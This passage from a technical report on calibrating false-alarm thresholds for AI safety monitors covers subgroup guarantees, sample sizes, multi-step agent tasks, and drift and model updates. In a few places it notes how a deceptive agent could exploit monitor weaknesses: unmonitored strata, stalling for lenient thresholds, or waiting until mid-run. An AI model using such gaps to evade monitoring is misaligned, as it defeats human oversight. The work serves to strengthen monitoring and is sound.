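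In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a weaker requirement, that the guarantee hold for every subgroup above a certain size. For example, an operator might want a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of harmless traffic. The operator could achieve this by keeping the overall rate below 0.1%, because even if all the false alarms fell in one such subgroup, its rate would be at most 1%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

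If inputs never repeat, any set of outputs is also the full set of outputs for some subgroup of inputs. The highest-scoring tenth of harmless outputs therefore counts as a subgroup, and the monitor may flag at most 1% of it, which is 0.1% of all harmless outputs.

In World B, where difficulty raises every score by one point, even the best rule with an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% catches only about 46 of the 100 harmful outputs. If the operator instead defines easy and hard groups in advance and sets a 1% false-alarm rate for each, the monitor catches about 75.

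### Guarantees that survive

Naming the groups in advance works because each group then has a fixed share of the traffic, so calibration data keep arriving for it. Lei and Wasserman use the term local validity for having the right error rate within each group. They also show that if the distribution changes smoothly across inputs, an operator can use ever smaller groups as data accumulate and approach the right error rate at every input. That result holds only in the limit, so an operator can't use it to work out how far off the rate is with the data at hand.

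Between a short list of groups and all possible subgroups, what matters is how flexible the collection of groups is. Barber and colleagues measure this by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the groups can split in every possible way. If each input is described by d numbers and a group consists of all inputs within some distance of a central point, the VC dimension is d + 1. They prove that thresholds close to the ideal ones for these groups are possible if the dimension is far below

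δn / (log n)²

where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is the smallest group's share of traffic. With the 32-number prompt summaries that Rubashevskii and colleagues used, the dimension would be 33. For groups of at least a tenth of traffic, the expression reaches 33 at roughly 37,000 cases, and the result requires it to be much larger. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that protecting every neighborhood of similar prompts takes far more data than protecting a few named groups.

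*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other partial solutions, including the limited classes of reweightings and the guarantees that hold for most calibration sets described earlier.

### Counting harmless cases

For a bound that holds on average over calibration sets, the smallest usable number of harmless cases follows from the split conformal formula. The position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ has to be at most n, which requires

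n + 1 ≥ 1/α

so a 1% target needs 99 cases.

An operator who wants confidence in the threshold actually set needs about three times as many. The most cautious finite threshold is the highest harmless calibration score. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all n calibration scores fall below the level that a share α of harmless scores exceed. For independent cases this has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring that to be at most δ gives the formula that Gao uses,

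n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The table shows the minimum number of harmless cases, with 95% confidence in all columns but the first.

| False-alarm target | One threshold, on average | One threshold | Ten strata, each separately | Ten strata, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 590 | 1,040 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 2,990 | 5,280 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 29,950 | 52,960 |

The values in the last column are higher because each of the ten strata has its own 95% guarantee, and any of them can fail. If the strata are independent and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its target, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Limiting each stratum's chance to 0.5% brings the overall chance back to about 5%.

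The totals for ten strata assume that the operator can collect equal numbers from each. If a stratum makes up 1% of harmless traffic, finding 299 cases by random sampling would take a sample of about 29,900. If the stratum depends only on the task, the operator can avoid most of that labelling by selecting the stratum's traffic before review. But some contexts may not produce 299 cases in a year. Repeating the same few tasks doesn't help much, because the formula assumes independent cases. For this reason, Gao counted ten attempts at one AgentDojo task as a single case.

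These minimums also produce very cautious thresholds. Suppose harmful outputs score three points higher than harmless ones on average, as in World B, and the operator wants 95% confidence in a 1% false-alarm rate. If the operator knew the distribution of harmless scores exactly, the monitor would catch 75% of harmful outputs. With 299 cases in a stratum it would typically catch about 57%, with 1,000 cases about 66%, and with 10,000 about 73%. An operator who splits 10,000 cases into ten equal strata therefore loses about seven percentage points of detection, so splitting improves detection only if the better-placed thresholds gain more than that.

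Vovk suggests keeping a typical category above about 100 cases. That is reasonable for a 5% target but barely enough to meet a 1% target on average. Even with several hundred cases, the error rate can vary widely. Vovk calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages, about 390 of them spam, with separate 5% error limits for spam and ordinary email. Over eight random splits of the data, the error rate on spam averaged 5.15% but ranged from 2.86% to 7.92%. Some of that variation comes from differences in the test messages.

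### When a stratum has too few cases

If a stratum has fewer cases than the minimum, a cleverer rule for setting the threshold from its own scores doesn't help. Aldirawi and Guo call this limit the local-support barrier. Suppose a stratum has 50 harmless calibration cases and the target false-alarm rate is 1%. Suppose also that some rule sets a finite threshold from those cases. Add a 51st harmless case that scores above the threshold, and shuffle all 51. Each is equally likely to be the new case, so there is a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, that the high-scoring one is new and triggers a false alarm. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee 1%, and only an infinite threshold does.

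In many uses of conformal prediction, this fallback is easy to recognize. Aldirawi and Guo tested their methods on images of diabetic eye disease, where a system lists the plausible grades of severity. If the system has too few calibration cases to set a finite threshold, it lists every grade, and a doctor can see that the list is useless. A monitor with an infinite threshold for a stratum raises no alarms there, which looks the same as finding nothing wrong. Its false-alarm rate and detection rate in that stratum are both 0%, and anyone who discovered this could route harmful work through it. Operators should therefore report the stratum as unmonitored, as Gao did with the browser tasks, instead of counting the absence of false alarms as a success.

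The requirement is higher for graded losses. If the largest possible loss is B and the target average loss is α, the number of calibration cases n in each group must satisfy n + 1 ≥ B/α. In the eye-disease data, a prediction could be off by up to four grades and the target average was 0.1, so each group needed at least 39 cases. When each grade was its own group, the second most severe grade had only 23.5 cases on average, so in all 100 random splits the system defaulted to including that grade in every list, regardless of the image. An operator who measured false alarms in minutes of lost work, with a maximum of 30 minutes and a target average of 0.1, would need at least 299 cases per group.

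Just above the minimum number of calibration cases, adding data can temporarily make a monitor raise fewer false alarms than the target allows. With 99 harmless cases and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest score among them, and the false-alarm rate is exactly 1% on average. With 198 cases, the threshold is still the highest score, but the average rate falls to about 0.5%. With 199, the threshold can drop to the second-highest score, and the rate returns to 1%.

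The barrier applies to rules that use only the stratum's own cases and involve no randomness. A random rule can do better. With 50 harmless cases, the monitor could raise an alarm 51% of the time when a new output scores higher than all of them. A harmless output scores that high one time in 51, so the false-alarm rate is 1% on average. In World B, this rule would catch nearly 40% of harmful outputs, compared with none for a silent monitor. But the monitor could then treat two identical outputs differently, which would be hard to explain to a user or an auditor.

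### Overlapping groups

Overlapping groups can reduce the amount of data needed. With ten yes-or-no features, collecting 299 harmless cases for each of the 1,024 combinations would take about 306,000 cases. If the operator wants a guarantee only for each feature rather than each combination, one case counts towards up to ten groups, and about 700 cases would be enough if each feature applied to half of all tasks.

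Aldirawi and Guo simulated three overlapping groups with 100 calibration cases and a 10% error limit. With a single threshold, a rare group had an error rate of 12.1%. Calibrating separately for all eight combinations of group membership lowered it to 0.5%, but only because the system often defaulted to its most cautious setting. Calibrating for each of the three groups and combining the results gave an error rate of 6.2%, which is within the limit and involves less unnecessary caution.

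A monitor that combines groups in this way raises an alarm only when a case's score exceeds the thresholds of all its groups. If one group has too few calibration cases, the monitor never raises an alarm on that group's members, even those that also belong to large groups. The operator should therefore leave such groups out of the calibration and accept that they have no guarantee of their own.

Aldirawi and Guo also tested a version in which every group gets the same threshold, set by the most demanding group. It was more efficient for some graded losses, but it offered no clear advantage when they defined groups by features of the input, as is usual in monitoring. A shared threshold also lets a shortage of data in one group affect all the others. In one setting with the eye-disease images, the group of severe cases had too little calibration data in 98% of the random splits. Across all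 patients, the system listed an average of 4.99 of the five grades with the shared threshold, compared with 3.77 when each group kept its own. A monitor calibrated this way would raise no alarms in any group because one group had too little data.

### Dealing with sparse strata

The simplest remedy is to merge strata. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this with a user-supplied hierarchy, moving up a level when a group has too little data. If debugging tasks in a rare programming language have too few cases, a monitor could use the threshold for all debugging tasks. The guarantee then covers debugging tasks as a whole, and those in the rare language may still have a higher false alarm rate than the rest.

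Regression lets an operator use data from other difficulty levels without merging them. If thresholds rise steadily over four levels, the operator can extend the line to a fifth level that has only 20 cases. This is sensible if the trend continues, but 20 cases can't show whether it does. Suppose the line gives a threshold of 3.33 and the right one for a 1% false-alarm rate is 4. The true false-alarm rate is then nearly 5%, yet more than a third of the time none of the 20 cases would score above 3.33. The method of Gibbs and colleagues doesn't rely on the trend if the fifth level is one of its groups, but that level then needs enough cases of its own. With five groups and 5,000 harmless cases, 20 of them at the fifth level, the method's lower bound on the false-alarm rate at that level is zero, so the monitor might never raise an alarm there.

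The remaining option is to set no threshold and send every output in the stratum to a reviewer or a stronger monitor. This is often practical for a rare stratum, but a busy one requires a lot of reviewing. The reviews also produce labelled cases, so the operator can set a threshold for a 1% target once reviewers have confirmed 299 independent harmless outputs.

### Choosing how finely to divide

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the groups when data are limited. The systems it covers act only on outputs that seem reliable, and the operator wants to certify that the error rate among those outputs is below a limit in every group. For a monitor, this is closer to limiting the share of harmful outputs among those that raise no alarm than to limiting false alarms, but the trade-off between fine groups and scarce data is similar.

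With a 10% error limit, a true error rate of 5% and 95% confidence over all groups together, an operator with one group needs 179 cases for an 80% chance of passing the certification test. Each group needs 287 cases if there are five groups, 450 if there are 50, and 600 if there are 500. The number per group rises slowly, but 500 groups still need 300,000 cases in total. The distance between the true error rate and the limit affects the requirement much more than the number of groups does. With 50 groups and a true rate of 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407 cases.

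Priye and colleagues then search for the best way to merge small groups into a chosen number of larger ones. They order the groups by estimated reliability and consider merging only neighbors. They score each possible merged group by multiplying its share of traffic by its chance of being certified. An algorithm finds the division with the highest total score, building it one merged group at a time.

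With the true error rates, this search certified an average of 15.7 percentage points more traffic than giving each merged group a similar amount of data. With estimated rates, the gain fell to 0.5 points because the search favored divisions that looked good by chance. Generating several candidate divisions and choosing between them on separate data raised the gain to 6 points. Much of that gain came from having several candidates and comparing them fairly. Dividing the groups at random, with similar amounts of data in each, was only about 2 points worse on average, and the median difference was zero. An operator probably doesn't need an elaborate search, but should fix the strata before looking at the calibration cases.

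Dividing traffic into more groups can raise the certified share, up to a point. In a test on film recommendations, going from one group to two raised it from 65% to 79%, because each group could have a more suitable threshold. Further division eventually lowered it as data ran short. Merging groups by reliability can produce groups that make no sense to users. When Priye and colleagues allowed merging only within the same type of request, such as requests about music, the certified share fell by about 17 to 25 points. Operators who have promised something to a particular group of users have to accept that reduction.

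### Knowing what the monitor misses

The minimums for false alarms all count harmless cases, which are usually plentiful. As Gao points out, having enough of them to set a threshold doesn't establish the detection rate. Estimating that rate requires harmful cases from the same stratum. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 10% of harmful outputs, an operator needs at least 29 of them, and the monitor has to catch them all. If one output in a thousand is harmful, reviewers would have to check about 29,000 outputs in each stratum to find 29 harmful ones, but only about 300 to find 299 harmless ones.

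Smaller samples leave wide margins of error in the estimated detection rate. If a monitor catches 16 of 20 harmful outputs in a stratum, the true detection rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Gao decided in advance to require 40 harmful test cases on AgentDojo before treating the results as adequate evidence, but the data contained only 38.

The local-support barrier also applies to an operator who sets thresholds by the miss rate, but each stratum then needs enough harmful cases rather than enough benign ones. To limit misses to 10%, averaged over calibration sets, a stratum needs at least nine harmful cases. With fewer, the only threshold that guarantees the limit is one that flags everything. This failure is easy to notice, but it makes the monitor useless in that stratum.

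The operator can therefore often use more strata to set thresholds than to check what they miss. But even a few harmful outputs can be enough to reveal a serious mistake, because the operator can apply two thresholds to the same outputs. In World A, raising the threshold on hard inputs from 2.59 to 3.33 cuts the detection rate there from about 66% to 37%. Out of 20 harmful outputs on hard inputs, about six would trigger an alarm at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. Twenty outputs are too few to measure either detection rate well, but enough to show that equalizing false alarms substantially reduces detection on hard inputs.

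## Whether the threshold should change as a task unfolds

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor that scores every step has more chances to raise a false alarm when the task is longer. The threshold might therefore depend on the length of the task. It might also depend on how far into the task a step comes, because a score that is normal halfway through may be unusual at the start.

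### How false alarms compound

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on a share p of harmless steps, and the scores of different steps are independent. A harmless task with n steps then triggers at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao calculates this for a false-alarm rate of 5% per step:

| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

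The scores of steps in the same task are rarely independent. If some harmless tasks have a feature that raises all their scores, false alarms cluster in those tasks. When each of a task's n steps has a false alarm rate of p, and the steps may not be independent, we know only that the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is between p and np. With 20 steps and a 5% rate per step, that could be anything from 5% to 100%, so an operator who cares about the rate per task has to measure it on whole tasks.

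The right unit for counting alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If the first alarm stops the agent, users care about the share of tasks that get stopped. If every alarm goes to a reviewer and the agent carries on, the total number of alarms matters more. Gao points out that several attempts or requests can belong to the same task, in which case the operator should count them together. An agent that runs for weeks has no such natural unit. If its steps are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within 1,000 steps is 63%, so a limit per day of work may make more sense.

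### Calibrating on each task's highest score

The operator can control the false-alarm rate per task by setting the threshold from the highest score in each harmless calibration task, as Schirmer and colleagues did with solutions and conversations. The conformal guarantee then applies to whole tasks, regardless of how the steps within a task depend on each other.

Long tasks trigger more false alarms than short ones at the same threshold, because the highest of 50 scores is usually higher than the highest of five. Suppose half of harmless tasks have five steps and half have 50, and each step's score is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of about 2.9 gives a 5% false-alarm rate over all tasks, but the rate is about 0.9% for short tasks and 9.1% for long ones. For both rates to be 5%, the threshold would have to be about 2.32 for short tasks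 and 3.08 for long ones.

Whether separate thresholds would help depends on how harmful steps are divided between short and long tasks. If harmful steps have an average score of 3, the shared threshold catches about 54% of them in tasks of either length, while the separate thresholds catch 75% in short tasks and 47% in long ones. If every step is equally likely to be harmful, ten out of eleven harmful steps are in long tasks, and the separate thresholds catch fewer overall, about 49%. If short and long tasks are equally likely to contain one harmful step, the separate thresholds catch more, about 61%.

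A task's length is also unknown until the task ends, but an operator could predict it from the task description, which the agent can't change. Raising the threshold as the number of steps grows would be riskier, because an agent could get a more lenient threshold by stalling.

### Thresholds that follow the usual course of a task

Scores may also rise and fall during a harmless task. Robotics researchers have tested thresholds that follow this pattern. They monitored robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The monitors predict whether the robot will fail, for example by dropping an object, so a false alarm here is an alarm during a successful run.

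Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use a method called functional conformal prediction, which treats the whole curve of scores from a run as one observation:

1. The operator collects successful runs, extends the shorter ones by repeating their last score, and divides the runs into two parts.
2. From the first part, the operator calculates the average score μ(t) at each time t. The spread σ(t) is the largest distance from that average at time t, leaving out runs that strayed unusually far.
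3. For each run in the second part, the operator calculates (score − μ(t)) / σ(t) at every time and keeps only the largest value.
4. The operator chooses a limit h that the desired share of these largest values stay below. The threshold at time t is μ(t) + h × σ(t).

Suppose h is 1.5. If successful runs average 0.2 at the start with a spread of 0.05, the threshold there is 0.275. If they average 0.4 in the middle with a spread of 0.2, the threshold there is 0.7. A score of 0.5 would trigger an alarm at the start but not in the middle.

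Each run in the second part contributes one number, so false alarms don't compound over the steps. If runs are exchangeable and the operator uses the split conformal formula to choose h, the false-alarm rate per run stays within the target. The method also corrects the score, since it applies a single limit h to a score adjusted for time.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares these bands with a simpler method that sets a separate quantile at each time. With a 5% target, the simpler method allows about 5% of successful runs to exceed the threshold at any given time, so the share that exceed it at some point during the run can be much higher. *ReAP* sets h to an ordinary quantile of the calibration runs, without the small correction in the conformal formula, so its bands don't have an exact guarantee.

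They also tried three ways of measuring time. Absolute time is the number of steps so far. Normalized time is that number divided by the average length of a successful run, because the current run's final length is unknown. The third splits normalized time into ten stages, each with one threshold. A run that lasts longer than expected keeps the last stage's threshold.

The table shows results for the part of their monitor that evaluates camera images, on ten simulated tasks with two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0. Time-weighted accuracy is the average of the share of successful runs without an alarm and the mean score for failed runs. A failed run's score is the fraction of the run remaining at the first alarm, or zero if there was no alarm. Alarm time is how far into a failed run the first alarm came, on average, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, with a missed failure counted as 1.

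| Time | Method | OpenVLA: accuracy | OpenVLA: alarm time | π0: accuracy | π0: alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Band | 0.671 | 0.450 | 0.750 | 0.466 |
| Normalized | Separate quantiles | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.703 | 0.318 |
| Absolute | Band | 0.535 | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.532 |
| Absolute | Separate quantiles | 0.486 | 0.203 | 0.711 | 0.299 |
| Stages | Band | 0.495 | 0.982 | 0.633 | 0.704 |
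| Stages | Separate quantiles | 0.522 | 0.784 | 0.657 | 0.488 |

A monitor that never raises an alarm, or raises one at the start of every run, has an accuracy of 0.5. Two of the six methods did no better than that on OpenVLA. Bands with normalized time worked best for both policies, but bands had no consistent advantage with the other measures of time. How the operator aligns runs of different lengths therefore mattered as much as the statistical method.

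This comparison doesn't include a constant threshold, but Park and colleagues tested two constant thresholds on the same collection of tasks. Their monitor is a small network that takes the robot policy's activations as input. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm.

| Threshold | OpenVLA, familiar tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, familiar tasks | π0, new tasks |
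|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 85.9% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 70.7% |
| Constant, calibrated | 85.0% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 70.3% |
| Band | 85.2% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |

The band performed almost the same as the calibrated constant on OpenVLA but much better on π0. The accuracies Park and colleagues report imply that, on familiar tasks, the constant caught just over half of π0's failures and the band about four-fifths. False alarms were slightly rarer with the band, so its advantage did not come from raising alarms more readily. However, π0 rarely fails, and each of the three test sets for familiar tasks probably contained fewer than 20 failures.

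Adding a second monitor can make false alarms compound again. Liu and colleagues add one that predicts what the robot's next movements will lead to, and they raise an alarm if either monitor does. If each monitor has a false-alarm rate of at most α, the combination can have a rate of up to 2α. In one test with OpenVLA and a 15% target, the two monitors raised false alarms on 14 and 13 of 75 successful runs, and the combination did on 21, or 28%. An operator can avoid this by calibrating the combined alarm directly.

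Results on robots may not carry over to software agents. A robot putting a mug on a plate has to reach for it, grasp it and place it in that order, so successful runs have similar stages at similar times. A coding agent's twentieth step might be reading a file in one task and running tests in another. The average score at that step would then be a poor guide to what is normal, and a band might be no better than a constant threshold. A deceptive agent, unlike a failing robot, could also choose when to misbehave. Park and colleagues' thresholds tend to be highest in the middle of a run, where successful runs vary most, and an agent that knew this could wait until then.

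### Anytime-valid tests

An anytime-valid test combines evidence from every step so far and caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the task runs. The e-valuator described earlier uses this idea when its limit is 1/ε. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to machines such as robot arms.

A barrier certificate is a function B that measures how close a machine is to danger. It is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe region, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. If B is 0.02 at the start, the machine has at most a 2% chance of ever leaving the safe region. When developers learn B from data, its expected value may still rise while the machine is in use, and the monitor looks for evidence of this.

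After each step, the monitor calculates a factor

1 + λ × (change in B)

where λ is a stake that it chose before the step and kept small enough to prevent a negative factor. It multiplies all the factors so far and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. With α = 5%, the limit is 20. Eight factors of 1.5 in a row are enough to reach it, but if the factors alternate between 1.5 and 0.5, the product shrinks by a quarter every two steps.

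If the certificate is valid, each factor averages at most 1, whatever happened before, so the product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavorable games. If the gambler had more than an α chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars, then by stopping there the gambler would end up with more than α × 1/α = $1 on average, which is impossible in such games. The chance of a false alarm during the whole run is therefore at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality.

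This test needs no calibration set, but only because a valid certificate guarantees how the factors behave. A monitor for an AI agent would need factors that average at most 1 on harmless work, given everything the agent has done so far. If harmless scores rise late in a task or on hard inputs and the factors don't account for this, false evidence accumulates. The test solves the problem of compounding, but the operator still has to know which scores are normal for harmless work in each context.

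Cao and colleagues also let the limit change over a task with a known maximum of K steps. At step t, it is

a^(K − t) / α

If a is above 1, the limit starts high and falls to 1/α, which makes early alarms less likely. The chance of a false alarm by step t is then at most α / a^(K − t). If a is below 1, the limit starts low and rises to 1/α, which allows earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee. In simulations with a valid certificate and α = 5%, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting position was 0.1% with the falling limit, 0.9% with the constant limit and 3.5% with the rising one.

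They then tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm, with faults such as reversed movements or a constant push. An alarm stopped the arm. They set α to 10%, so the constant limit was 10, while the rising limit started at about 3.7. The table shows how many of the 180 faulty runs left the safe workspace.

| Monitor | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|
| None | 83 (46%) |
| Falling limit | 65 (36%) |
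| Constant limit | 40 (22%) |
| Rising limit | 19 (11%) |

No run without a fault triggered an alarm under the rising limit, although the guarantee allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 27%. But these results don't show that the limit should rise, because a constant limit of 3.7 would have the same guarantee and would never raise an alarm later than the rising limit. The rising limit may cause fewer false alarms in practice, but showing this would require a direct comparison.

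Accumulating evidence also takes time. Under some faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to stop it. An agent that can delete a database with one command would leave even less time, so an operator would also need a check on individual actions.

### Alarms before and after a failure begins

A monitor that raises an alarm on every failed task may still raise it too late to help. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured this for a simple failure, in which a language model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. They marked the token at which each loop began and trained probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens earlier. They set one threshold per probe so that at most 5% of normal responses in the validation data triggered an alarm at any point.

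The table shows results for probes on three unmodified models. The random alarms have the same false-alarm target.

| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses with an alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| First alarm before the loop, among those with an alarm | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| The same for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
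| Tokens flagged in the 256 before the loop | 19% | 9% | 3% |
| Tokens flagged after the loop began | 87% | 64% | 57% |

The probes detected nearly every loop on all three models but usually gave a warning on only two of them, even though AUROC over whole responses was above 0.99 for all three probes. A rule that could never give a warning, because it flagged only the last token of a response that had reached the length limit, also scored above 0.99.

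In these data, a long response was evidence of failure. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after a normal response would have ended. The probes also flagged more tokens in normal responses as those responses got longer. An operator could raise the threshold for late tokens to even out these false flags, but might then miss loops, which also tend to come late. Adjusting the threshold for difficulty poses the same problem when harm is more common on hard inputs.

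De Negri and colleagues also define a stricter rule that raises an alarm only after m flagged tokens in a row. This can greatly reduce the buildup of false alarms over a task. In a task with 20 independent steps and a 5% chance of a false flag at each, the chance of at least one false flag is 64.2%, but the chance of two in a row is only about 4.4%. The reduction is smaller when neighboring scores tend to be high together, as they usually are for tokens.

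Requiring m consecutive flagged tokens, rather than one, delays the alarm by at least m − 1 tokens if the threshold stays the same. Because this rule causes fewer false alarms, the operator can lower the threshold, so the alarm may come earlier or later overall. With these probes, a long required run would probably be better for detecting loops than for warning of them, because the probes flagged most tokens after a loop began but few just before it. The rule is also unsuitable for harm that takes only one step.

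Waiting can still be worthwhile when scores are unstable and a short delay does little damage. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested this on records of real business processes, using predicted probabilities of a bad outcome. Delaying alarms led to lower net costs than raising them as soon as the probability crossed the threshold. Changing the threshold as a case progressed could also reduce costs, because late alarms prevent less harm.

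## What happens when the traffic, the model or its users change

An operator sets thresholds from past cases, so the error rates hold only while new cases resemble the old ones. Difficulty-dependent thresholds still work well when the mix of easy and hard inputs changes. They help little when a new kind of task appears or the developer updates the model, and they create a new problem when users can choose which threshold applies to them.

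### A different mix of inputs

Suppose hard inputs rise from 10% to 30% of the harmless traffic in the running example, perhaps because a software company signs up. If scores on each kind of input stay the same, the fixed threshold's overall false-alarm rate becomes

0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 5.6% ≈ 2%

so reviewers get twice as many false alarms as before. Separate thresholds keep the rate at 1%, as in the earlier example with 25% hard inputs.

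The extra false alarms may be worth having. In World A, harm is about nine times as common on hard inputs as on easy ones, so the new mix raises the number of harmful outputs from 100 to about 189 for every 100,000 harmless ones. The fixed threshold catches about 125 of these, and the separate thresholds catch about 85. In World B, where harm is equally common on easy and hard inputs, the fixed threshold catches only about five more harmful outputs than before and raises 1,000 more false alarms.

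An operator could bring the overall rate back to 1% by raising the fixed threshold to about 2.90. But the monitor would then catch 54% of harmful outputs on easy inputs instead of 66%, although nothing about easy inputs has changed. With a single threshold, the share of harmful outputs the monitor catches on one kind of task depends on what other people use the system for.

An operator who knows the strata can find the new threshold without new labels. The operator gives each hard calibration case a weight of 3, because hard inputs are three times as common as before, and each easy case a weight of 7/9. The new threshold is the score below which 99% of the total weight falls.

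When the strata are unknown, the operator has to estimate the weights. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using the safety classifier's internal summary of each text. This failed silently for three of the four safety classifiers. Each summary contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but there were only 300 calibration cases, so the second classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It gave every old case the same weight, the lowest allowed, so the weighting had no effect.

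Compressing the summaries to 32 numbers helped on the one type of change that Leong retested. With Llama Guard, the share of cases in which the system kept the correct label among its options rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target. However, the calibration cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the result provides little evidence about a change in harmless traffic.

### Noticing that scores have changed

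Leong also tested a drift detector, which looks for changes in the scores without using labels. It compares the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference set. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score, and raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares exceeds a limit. When traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, the detector raised an alarm after about 40 prompts on average.

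The detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and code. Resetting its limit on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The detector flags drift rather than individual outputs, but false alarms in both cases have a similar cause. Here, a limit set on one kind of harmless traffic was too strict for another.

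A drift detector can also miss changes that matter. In the running example, the rise in hard inputs doubles the false-alarm rate but moves the two shares apart by at most 0.08, which is below the limit of about 0.19 in one of Leong's tests. An operator who already sorts inputs by difficulty can count the hard ones instead, and would easily notice a rise from about 100 to about 300 among 1,000 harmless inputs.

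### New kinds of task

Conditional thresholds cover only the strata the operator has calibrated. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tests systems on groups absent from their calibration data. The systems accept a case if its risk score is low enough and otherwise leave it undecided. The operator sets an error limit for accepted cases, and the calibration rule is supposed to meet that limit with 90% confidence.

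The simulation used six groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the score detected them. It either mixed all six groups into both the calibration and test data, or calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded the limit with a rule based on exact binomial calculations.

| Error limit | All groups in calibration | New groups | New groups, strictest threshold |
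|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

Under this rule and a second one with a similar guarantee, the systems exceeded their limits in 9% to 30% of trials when they met groups left out of calibration, and in at most 1% when calibration included every group. The data and the rules were the same, so the difference must have arisen because the calibration and test data were no longer exchangeable, as the guarantees assume.

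The last column shows the results of a cautious remedy, in which Zhou and Wang calculated a threshold for each calibration group and applied the strictest one to everything. This nearly always kept errors within the limit, but with a 10% limit, the share of cases the system accepted fell from 62% to 2%. The remedy also doesn't formally guarantee that errors will stay within the limit, because a new group could be harder than any of the old ones.

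The failures depended heavily on which groups were new. In a test on real and AI-generated images, the system was calibrated on images from four generators and then judged images from three others. When the limit was 20%, the system never exceeded it if at most one of the three hardest generators was new. It exceeded the limit in 21% of runs when two of them were new and in every run when all three were.

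As in the certification tests by Priye and colleagues, the limit here applies to errors among accepted cases, not to false alarms. An operator who wants to limit false alarms on new tasks would have to do the opposite and apply the highest existing threshold. In World B, using a threshold of 3.33 for all inputs would catch about 41 of the 100 harmful outputs instead of 75.

Even a threshold of 3.33 might be too low for a new kind of task. If harmless outputs on that task scored 2 on average, this threshold would flag about 9% of them, and the fixed threshold of 2.59 would flag about 28%. It is safer to send unfamiliar tasks to reviewers, as with any other stratum that has too few cases.

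### A new version of the model

Updating the monitored model can change the monitor's scores even if the inputs stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured this for probes that read a model's activations and flag harmful prompts. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold.

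The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. The table shows five of the comparisons. The ratios are averages over many random splits of the harmless prompts.

| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
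| OLMo 2 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first update raised the average false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, and users would soon have complained. The last update was more dangerous because it halved the detection rate while the monitor raised fewer alarms, which an operator could mistake for an improvement.

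AUROC can miss such changes because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Adding the same amount to every score keeps the ranking the same but pushes more scores over the threshold. In the running example, adding 0.5 to every score would raise the overall false-alarm rate from 1% to about 3% with the fixed threshold and 3.4% with separate thresholds. Separate thresholds don't help here because scores shift for both easy and hard inputs.

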